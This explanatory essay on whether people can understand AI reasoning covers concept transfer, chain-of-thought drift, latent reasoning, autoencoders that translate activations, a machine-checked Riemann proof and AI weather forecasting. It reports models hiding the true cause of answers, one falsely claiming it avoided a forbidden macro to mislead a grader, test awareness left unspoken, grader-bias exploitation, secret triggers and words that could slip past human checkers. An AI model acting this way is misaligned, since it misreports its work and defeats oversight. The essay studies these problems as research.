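| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions work nearly as well as the words. But a high score doesn't guarantee an accurate description. In the description for wrong answers, for example, the model is supposed to reply with random words or strings of characters, misspell things and perhaps refuse. Following it will certainly make the model wrong, even more so than in the training examples, but replying this way is a cruder idea than giving an incorrect answer.

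The word "lack" showed the difficulty more clearly. In an informal trial, Gemma offered it as a synonym for the new word that meant a single-sentence answer. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, had never seen the new word, but the same request cut its median reply from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated but that reliably produces the behaviour in machines. Similarly, asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma more flattering.

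Both models come from Google and may have learned the association from similar data, so it is unclear how widely such synonyms are shared. The synonyms are still a problem for any bottleneck made of words. "Lack" would at least puzzle a reader, but "unrivaled" looks like an ordinary request for quality. Such a word could mean the same thing to two models but something different to the person checking their messages.

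The test also shows only that a description works on a machine. To find out whether it teaches people anything, researchers would have to test whether people given the description could predict the model's answers. Most of the trained words stood for things people already understand, such as brevity. The closest to a machine concept was a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the new word and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. The word conveyed the concept from one model to another, but the experiment did not test whether a person could learn to recognise it.

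### Reading science out of a model

People can also study a scientific model to learn about the world. In a recent example, a classifier learned to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. It was based on Pleiades, a model of human DNA built by the company Prima Mente, and used samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how researchers looked for the signals the classifier relied on. The nine internal features responsible for most of its performance all tracked the length of the fragments. The researchers had expected to find methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that earlier studies had linked to the disease.

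To check this, they built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths. They selected 11 measurements from 2,478 candidates and tested the result on 25 people from a separate study. Given one person with Alzheimer's and one without, it would score the patient higher 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 55% for a classifier using only methylation. With so few people, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (56% to 95% for fragment length and 29% to 79% for methylation) and overlap, so the advantage is not established. A final classifier that also used methylation and cell types reached 84% on the same people, but only 51% on data from people with Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to detect neurodegeneration in general.

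Fragment length was already a familiar concept in cancer research, but the researchers had lacked a reason to try it on Alzheimer's. A bottleneck would have blocked this discovery if it allowed only properties already linked to the disease, but not if it allowed any known property of DNA. Goodfire warns that the signal might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. Larger validation studies are under way, and Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *Prima Mente Unlocks Early Stage Alzheimer's Diagnostics with Epigenome Model* reports that the company is also following people over time.

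*Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) goes further in one respect, because it extracts a working method from scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The researchers found a geometric structure inside the model that corresponds to how blood cells form, turned it into an algorithm that competes with existing methods, and compressed that algorithm into a form that people can interpret. Biologists have studied how blood cells form for decades, so this too is better evidence that people can extract knowledge from a model than that the model had a concept they lacked.

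Results from other models are mixed. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) note in *From Observation to Insight* that researchers have found well-established concepts, such as binding sites, inside models of proteins. But in scGPT and a similar model, the circuits researchers examined reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. This is compatible with the blood-cell result, since an algorithm can classify cells well without information about causes. Posner and colleagues conclude that such methods interpret the model rather than the world, and that developers should therefore train models to learn reusable mechanisms from the start.

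*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) accepts the gap between model and world but draws a milder conclusion. It treats a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis for scientists to test with new data or experiments. On this view, the Alzheimer's researchers proceeded correctly but have completed only the early steps.

### Can people learn fast enough?

Teaching people takes a lot of expert time. Schut and colleagues needed four champions, who worked through 36 to 48 hard puzzles each, to cover 13 concepts, and the players still missed more than half of the final puzzles. More time might have helped. The student networks learned far more easily. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. If machines can pass concepts to one another this easily, people may fall further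 behind even if they could learn each concept individually.

AlphaZero was also an unusually stable subject, as it had been published about five years before the preprint appeared. But by the time people have learned a language model's concepts, its successor may use different ones.

How much this matters depends on what the concept is about. If fragment length indicates Alzheimer's, doctors can use it long after Pleiades is obsolete, and one grandmaster who has learned an idea from AlphaZero can teach it to others. The effort of teaching such a concept is spread over many people and many years. A concept that describes a particular model's habits, such as what Gemma counts as a good answer, may be of little use after the next update. Overseers need many concepts of this kind before they approve a decision. They would have to concentrate on the few that affect dangerous choices, and test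 after each update whether those concepts still predict the model's behavior.

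## Observation: language models that reason in words

The chain of thought is the most widely used human-concept bottleneck. Developers read it to find out how a model reached its answer. This doesn't work if the text becomes unreadable, or if it is readable but leaves out what determined the answer.

### How reasoning drifts from ordinary language

Developers first train a language model to predict human text, and often then to imitate worked examples. Both stages keep its writing close to ordinary language. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the text that led to successful answers more likely. In maths and programming, a computer can check the final answer, so nobody has to grade the steps. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the quantity that such training maximises as the probability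 of the right answer *y* to a question *x*, added up over every chain of thought *z* that the model might write:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

The formula has no term for whether anyone can read *z*. A model that writes "3 notebooks at $4 cost $12" and one that writes "nb 3·4 twelve ok" get the same reward if they reach the right answer equally often. Sullivan and Koller prove that this kind of training allows unlimited drift from human language, while imitating a fixed set of examples allows only limited drift.

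To test whether drift happens in practice, they trained three small models on grade-school maths problems, both by reinforcement learning and by imitation of worked solutions. They then showed three other language models parts of each model's reasoning, without the question, and measured how often these readers could guess that model's answer. A negative number in the last column of the table means that reinforcement learning produced less readable text than imitation did.

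| Model | Right before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and much of its gain came from learning to stop once it had answered. Llama and Gemma had to learn new methods, and their text became harder to follow. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour. This explanation is plausible, though it rests on only three models, which also differ in other ways. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports a related case, in which reinforcement learning left a model unchanged. The model already solved every training problem, so every attempt earned the same reward and training did not favour one over another.

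Drift can also change what words refer to while the words stay the same. One of the Llama models wrote about the cost of a dog when it was calculating the cost of grooming it. Drift is also hard to predict. Llama models that differed only in the random seed used for reinforcement learning were worse at following each other's reasoning than Llama models trained by imitation, and the same was true of Gemma. Developers therefore can't assume that a closely related model will be able to interpret the text for them.

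### Does unreadable text help the model?

Some drift is far more severe. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found fragments such as "Ear illusions" and "But forging above" in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. These could be noise or a shorthand that the model uses to reason.

Some evidence suggests that text can be useful to a model even when people cannot read it. Sullivan and Koller checked that their drifted models used the text they had generated. They also cite work by Zhu and colleagues, who prompted language models to compress text into a form that people cannot read, with little loss for the models that read it. But neither result shows whether "Ear illusions" was useful to GPT-5.

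One way to test whether a model relies on its written reasoning is to remove the text and see whether the model still succeeds. *Ceiling of a Task* describes several versions of this test, which replace the chain of thought with neutral filler of the same length, shuffle it, or cut it short. They also check whether the right answer still appears in the altered text, since the model could then copy it. A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model relied on its reasoning, because the altered text may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Corrections to a concept bottleneck model can lower its accuracy for the same reason.

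### The price of readability

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without any worked examples. The model's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains how the company made the next model, R1, more readable. DeepSeek first trained R1 on examples of reasoning, including some from R1-Zero that people had filtered and corrected, and it added a reward for keeping to one language.

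*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a test of the language reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model's language became steadily less consistent without the reward but stayed consistent with it. With the reward, performance stayed about the same in maths and fell slightly in coding. This is weak evidence that readability harms reasoning, though researchers often cite it for that claim. The loss was small and appeared on only one of two benchmarks, and the reward depended only on which language the model used, not on whether the text made sense.

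*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger drop in performance when QwQ-32B-Preview was blocked from producing any English apart from formulas. Without this restriction, the model mixed languages in 77% of its answers to Chinese maths problems. The restriction lowered accuracy on a set of 500 problems by 5.6 percentage points, but raised it on questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. Li and colleagues suggest that the model reasons better in Chinese on the exam questions but switches to English out of habit. They also point out that blocking words as a model writes may itself reduce accuracy, so a model that had learned to write only in Chinese might lose less.

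In one of the switches, the model wrote "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero. Chinese has two obvious equivalents, but one can also mean "meaningless" and the other can suggest that nobody has supplied a definition yet. Chinese mathematicians still express the idea, and a bilingual reader would easily understand the mixed sentence. So the 5.6 points measure the loss from confining the model to one human language, which could be quite different from the loss from confining it to human concepts.

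*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning can pull a model's reasoning back to whichever language dominated its original training text, rather than towards a private code. It also finds severe losses of performance in languages that have little text. The reasoning may then be in excellent English, but a user who reads only Swahili still can't read it.

Rewards for brevity have a clearer effect on style. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026), training for shorter reasoning produced telegraphic notes such as "cosine even, sine odd". A later phase of training for accuracy improved the answers and mostly restored ordinary sentences.

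Developers can also reward clarity directly. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) has a model write reasoning for several other models, called listeners, to follow. Training for correct answers alone lowered readability scores by 2.1 points, while training only for faithful reasoning raised them by 1.5. The combined method scored 94.1. The differences are small, and the scores came from a language model, so they may not match what people find easy to read.

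### Must better reasoning be less readable?

Sullivan and Koller argue that the tradeoff is unavoidable. They prove that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can earn. They define drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what people would write and what the model writes, counting the reasoning and the answer together, and the result depends on this definition.

Consider a question that people answer correctly 90% of the time, and a model that writes its reasoning exactly as people do but answers more reliably. If the only alternative is a single wrong answer, the drift is:

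0.9 × ln(0.9 / p) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / (1 − p))

where *p* is the model's chance of being right.

| Model's chance of being right | Drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.99% | 0.60 |

Drift grows without limit as the model approaches perfection, even though the words of its reasoning stay the same. So the theorem doesn't show that a better model must be harder to read.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can lie entirely in the answers, but reply that if people reason wrongly about a problem, and a model writes the same reasoning but gives the right answer, the text no longer means what it used to. This is a good point about problems nobody can solve in ordinary language. But a model that always reasoned like the best mathematicians would also have drifted far from people in general, and mathematicians could still read it. Sullivan and Koller also say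 that the theorem does not show how much drift a given improvement needs in practice, and they have not yet tested it experimentally.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Readable text can still omit the reason for an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code to the prompt saying that even numbers would earn a reward, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They had changed nothing else, so they knew the added line was the cause. Small changes to the prompt altered this behaviour, and it did not appear in the public version of the model.

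In another test, researchers asked the same model to do a sum with a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Its internal activity indicated that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A reader of the transcript would assume that 491 came from the tool.

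Both tasks are easy enough for the model to do without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues argue that written reasoning should be more informative when a problem is too hard to solve without it. The compression experiment fits this argument. Training for brevity sharply shortened the reasoning on easy problems, where the model could do without much of it, but the longest reasoning on hard problems stayed near the maximum length.

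A hard task forces a model to write down what it needs for the next step, but that may not include its reason for choosing a method. During one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. It gave no reason for the line in its written output, but a translation of its internal activity referred to misleading a grader.

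As models improve, they can do harder tasks internally. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. So even if an evaluation shows that a model needs its chain of thought for a task, the next model may not need it.

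### Reasoning in vectors

Developers can also remove the bottleneck on purpose. At each step, an ordinary language model computes a long list of numbers, called a vector, uses it to choose a word, and takes that word as its next input. Choosing a word discards much of the information in the vector. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, a method that feeds the vector back into the model without first choosing a word.

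The advantage of a vector is that it isn't limited to one line of reasoning. A person solving a maze on paper has to write "go left" or "go right". According to *The Latent Space* (2026), a Coconut vector can represent both possibilities at once, so the model can explore several paths side by side. In the original tests, which used the small model GPT-2, Coconut raised accuracy from 77.5% to 97.0% on a logic task that requires searching among many paths, and it used less than a third as many steps as written reasoning. But on grade-school maths it scored 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning.

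Later work gives reasons for caution about these gains. *MUX* (2026) cites a finding that models trained with several of these methods learn shortcuts, reaching the answer without the intended reasoning. Tying each vector to particular written steps reduces the shortcuts but makes it harder for the vectors to represent several possibilities at once, which was their main attraction. *GTS* (2026) reports that researchers have done little to test whether models that reason in vectors improve when given more time to think, as models that reason in words do.

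A compromise is to have a model reason in a set of invented symbols. In *Thinking Without Words* (2026), accuracy on three benchmarks rose as the set of symbols grew, then levelled off and declined slightly. Without a warm-up stage first, reinforcement learning left the models no better than the one they started from, whatever the number of symbols. So models do not easily develop a useful private language from nothing, at least at this scale.

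In late 2026, leading models such as Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra still write a chain of thought. The published gains from reasoning in vectors come mostly from smaller models. Astra's reported change of architecture is the main sign that a leading developer may be moving away from words. For now, it is more certain that models do more of their work in the computation between words than they used to.

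### Translating internal activity into text

If the reasoning is no longer in the text, researchers can try to read it from the internal activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool for this called a natural language autoencoder, which has two parts. A translator receives a vector from inside the model and describes it in a few short paragraphs. A reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards the translator when the reconstruction is close:

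score = 1 − (reconstruction error / variation among the vectors)

A score of 0 means the description is no better than guessing the average vector, and 1 means perfect recovery. The translators scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The translations have led to discoveries that the researchers could confirm by other means. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one case, the only obvious hint of Russian in the user's message was a mention of vodka, but the translations referred to Russian even before that point. The researchers then found training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in their original languages.

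They also used the tool to estimate how often the model suspects a test without saying so. They translated its activity at 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any translation mentioned a test. This flagged 4% of responses in ordinary coding sessions, so they treated anything up to about 5% as noise. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. Making the questions more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they tried, which supports their interpretation. But the experiment doesn't show that the suspicion affected what the model did. They have better evidence of an effect in the odd-number task. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in a translation, converted the difference back into a vector and added it to the model's activity, the model gave odd numbers more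 often.

The translations also contain many false statements. For example, when given a text about Korean royal history, the translator named a historical source that does not appear in the text. The translator is more reliable about themes than details, and more reliable when it repeats a claim across neighbouring words. Training improved the reconstruction but did not reduce the errors.

A good reconstruction does not require a sensible description. The translator starts by imitating another Claude model's guesses about what a model might be thinking. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that a translator that started from absurd guesses did nearly as well at reconstruction, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The autoencoder's two parts were apparently using a code in which words no longer had their usual meanings, which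 is a form of leakage through whole sentences.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French, and found that the reconstruction barely worsened. This is good evidence against a code based on spelling or word order, but weaker evidence against one based on meaning. If "a ship in a storm" had come to stand for "the answer is odd", its French translation could convey the same hidden message.

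Anthropic already runs some production monitors based on tools that translate activity into text. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that such tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That seems right, given the false statements they produce, but they can still help investigators decide where to look.

### Can a translation reveal a concept without a word?

Some tools can show only words that already exist. The J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved (*Circuits Updates*, 2026), converts the activity in a model's middle layers into a list of items from the model's vocabulary. If the model is using a concept that has no word, the list can at best contain the words closest to it in meaning, and a reader may mistake one of them for the concept itself.

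A translator that writes sentences can do better, because it can describe a concept it has no word for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested theirs on a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit supposed flaws in the programs that grade AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. A sparse autoencoder found features for some of the individual flaws but none for the general idea of acting on the graders' known biases, which the translator described explicitly. However, the model had learned that idea from documents in English, so people had already put it into words.

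The translator's training makes it less likely to find anything stranger. It starts from one language model's guesses, in ordinary concepts, about another's thoughts, and a penalty keeps it from moving far from that starting point. Without this start, some early translators produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The constraint that makes the translations readable may therefore also hide unfamiliar content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable". Their example is a model with a built-in secret trigger that it may be unable to describe, even though other methods can detect it.

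Reconstruction scores of 0.6 to 0.8 mean that the descriptions leave out between 20% and 40% of the variation in the vectors. Much of that may be irrelevant detail. Researchers could test this by replacing a model's activity with the reconstruction while the model works on a problem. If its answers changed in a regular way, the description would have left out something that mattered. Researchers could then try to teach people the missing pattern from examples, as Schut and colleagues did with chess.

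## Observation: scientific results checked before they are understood

People sometimes accept a scientific result before anyone can explain it in familiar concepts. This is reasonable if they can check the result another way. For example, a computer can check a mathematical proof that nobody has read, and people can compare a weather forecast with what happened.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

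The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeta function, written ζ. The function takes in complex numbers, which have a "real" and an "imaginary" part. The hypothesis is:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2

The inputs that make ζ zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, the standard formula for counting primes is always close to the true count. For primes below a million, the formula gives 78,628 and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies an error of less than 550 here, and the actual error is 130.

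On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Alpöge published no conventional paper, only a short announcement with a rough outline of the argument. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes an expert who could make no sense of the outline and took the proof seriously only because of the Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

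Mathematicians could use the theorem immediately. In 1976, Gary Miller devised a test for prime numbers that always gives the right answer if a generalised form of the hypothesis is true. Alpöge proved that form too, so Miller's test is now guaranteed to be correct, although nobody yet understands the proof.

Some mathematicians objected to the release. Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Persiflage, a mathematician, disagrees in the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026). A proof used to exist only if its author understood it, but that is no longer true, and Persiflage sees no reason why Alpöge should have thrown the proof away.

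### What the computer checks

A Lean proof is a chain of small steps. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write them as 2m and 2n, add them to get 2m + 2n, and rewrite this as 2(m + n). Lean's kernel, the program that does the final checking, checks that a rule of logic permits each step, whether or not anyone understands the step.

The chain must also prove the right statement. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posed eight days before the release. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

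The first and third questions matter because someone could cheat with definitions. If the code defined ζ as the constant 1, it would never be zero and the hypothesis would be trivially true. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore used Mathlib's existing statement, which experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. To guard against bugs, the communities ran several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. The checkers worked from an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

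Checking the proofs took far less effort than understanding them would have. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker finished in under half an hour. Rubinstein (2026) found in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Human concepts were still essential, but only for the statement, a single sentence about ζ that experts had to understand. The 17-million-line proof could use any concepts.

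The check does not show which steps matter most, why the approach works or where else it might work. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

A readable paper published with a Lean proof may not fill this gap. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined OpenAI's earlier result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. A reader who trusted the computer check would have believed that it covered the paper's argument. The Lean proof would still establish the theorem, but the reader might have learned a faulty reason for it.

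### Are the ideas new?

Much of the proof's length, seventeen million lines, had ordinary causes, so length alone does not show a very alien way of thinking. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools it needs, many of them established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib. Alpöge also admits that the code is full of junk, according to Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026).

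Volunteers who tried to delete unused code could remove only about 8%. But on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite that was about 76,000 lines long, some 230 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves the same theorems. Length alone is therefore poor evidence that a proof contains alien concepts. A short proof could contain them too, so mathematicians have to look at the ideas.

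Alpöge traces the central idea to a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a related problem. Stepanov proved an upper limit on the number of points on a curve by finding a function that has a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros, counting repeats. If each zero counts three times, as the zero of (x − 1)³ does, the polynomial has at most 12/3 = 4 different zeros, and the limit is lower still if each counts more times.

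Mathematicians normally find out how many times a zero counts by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge and Claude instead chained together theta lifts, an established way of turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. The chain was surprisingly long. Claude suggested about √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, or a thousand for a sum up to a million. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the whole argument as one hard estimate, which uses these chains along with other known tools, followed by two well-understood transformations.

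Other early readings also suggest that the proof combines familiar tools in a new way. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says that the proof appears to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large network of links between number theory and the study of symmetry. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls that Terence Tao had predicted in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, and so far it looks more like a new connection.

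In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tony Zador, who is not a mathematician, used automated analysis to assign the steps of five Lean proofs to 35 fields of mathematics. By this rough measure, the Riemann proof covered 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields, both the highest figures of the five. But the analysis had to put every step in one of the 35 existing fields, so it could not have revealed a new one.

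Mathematicians have not yet learned much from the proof. Rubinstein's working guide, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but proves none of them outright. Williams reports that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. There is some reason for optimism, since *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, October 2026) reported that experts had already worked through an earlier AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis.

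Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove a result and more for what he calls digestion, which includes finding the result's "right proof rather than its first proof". *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes academic credit for explanations that show how someone might have thought of an idea. Both proposals encourage understanding without making it a condition for accepting a theorem, unlike STOC, which requires authors to explain their papers on video.

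### Forecasting hurricanes

Forecasters cannot prove that a forecast is right, but they can build up a track record. AFP reported in November 2026 that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. People in a storm's path can therefore get a warning of the same quality a day sooner.

Conventional weather models divide the atmosphere into cells and use equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each cell changes over a few minutes. A three-day forecast with ten-minute steps takes 432 rounds of calculation. DeepMind's model doesn't solve these equations. DeepMind trained the version introduced in 2025 on reconstructions of past global weather and records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones. Scientists use physical models to fill gaps in the reconstructions, so some physics enters indirectly.

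The model's forecasts are in familiar terms, such as wind speed and the position of the storm's centre, even though its internal calculations may not be. That is enough for scoring. The US National Hurricane Center measures the distance between where a forecast put the storm's centre and where the centre really was, according to a careful reconstruction of its path. To allow for storms that are easy to predict, it also compares the error with that of a simple baseline, which uses only the storm's current motion and the habits of past storms:

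skill = (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

If the baseline misses by 400 km on average and a model by 100 km, the model's skill is 75%.

Averages can hide rare failures. Ten forecasts that each miss by 100 km have the same average error as nine that miss by 50 km and one that misses by 550 km. Rare failures also take a long time to find. If a model fails badly on 1% of storms, there is about a 5% chance that 300 storms will pass without a bad failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The Atlantic has about 14 named storms a year, so observing 300 takes more than two decades.

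A physical explanation can help with storms unlike any on record, because the laws of motion hold in every storm. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested another AI weather model, FourCastNet, on storms stronger than any in its training data. They removed all storms of Category 3 and above from that data, and the model badly underestimated Category 5 storms, the strongest kind. But when they removed strong storms from only one ocean region, the model could still forecast them there to some extent, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

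Physical models can fail as well, because they approximate anything smaller than a grid cell. In October 2023, Hurricane Otis grew from a tropical storm to Category 5 in about a day before hitting Acapulco, and forecasters' models gave almost no warning. When a physical model fails, meteorologists can investigate which approximation was at fault, but a learned model has fewer parts they can check for the cause.

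### Is prediction without understanding knowledge?

Zador defends prediction without understanding, or at least doubts that it lacks much. Newton's laws predicted where the planets would be and also explained why, but AI is now separating prediction from explanation. Zador argues that people feel they understand something when they have a theory small enough to run in their heads. A larger theory might work just as well without giving them that feeling. Zador suggests that a proof nobody can follow may be the mathematical equivalent of such a theory.

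De Toffoli and Duede take the opposite view in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that, for people, proofs have had to be intelligible and shareable to justify belief. Someone who follows a proof has reasons to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word, and can in principle check everything alone.

Few mathematicians meet this standard for everything they believe. De Toffoli and Duede grant that mathematicians rely on each other outside their own specialities. A commenter on Persiflage's post adds that nobody understands the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry that mathematicians still accept. Anyone can rerun the Lean check, though they would have to trust the checking program. De Toffoli and Duede are right that the Lean proof gives mathematicians less than they want, but mathematicians now know that the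 Riemann hypothesis is true.

The critics' concern applies better to forecasting than to proofs, because a forecasting record covers only the kinds of weather that have occurred, while a checked proof covers every zero of the zeta function, including those that nobody will ever calculate. Caloric theory also predicted well until people used it outside its domain. Understanding can help people find such limits before they cross them, so it is more than the feeling that Zador describes.

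### When a check can replace an explanation

People can safely do without an explanation if they have a check that tests what they care about, that the AI cannot influence, and that is complete before anyone relies on the result. The Lean check meets all three conditions. If mathematicians had insisted on understanding the proof first, they might have waited years for the theorem without becoming any more certain of it. Doctors could also use a blood test for Alzheimer's disease that nobody can explain, if it had worked in large enough trials on new patients.

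Hurricane forecasts meet the first two conditions, since a storm does not respond to forecasts. But people have to decide whether to leave before they can know if a forecast was right. For ordinary storms, they can rely on the model's record instead. For a storm of unprecedented strength, there is no relevant record, so forecasters have good reason to keep physical models and to treat a large disagreement with them as a warning.

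Sometimes none of the conditions hold. In ARC's example of the diamond in the vault, the AI's plan can tamper with the camera that people would use to check the outcome. If an AI proposed releasing an engineered microbe that nobody could recall, the first full test would be the release itself, which would be too late to prevent a disaster. Unless people rejected the plan, an explanation in human concepts might be their only way to find the flaw in time. The explanation would have to give the real reason for the plan, and a fluent account that left out the microbe's side effects would be worse than no explanation.

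Developers could try to check an AI's plan more like a mathematical result, by having the AI prove that the plan is safe. Someone would still have to write down what the proof must establish. The Riemann hypothesis could be stated in one sentence because experts agreed on what every word meant, but nobody has a comparable definition of "harmless".
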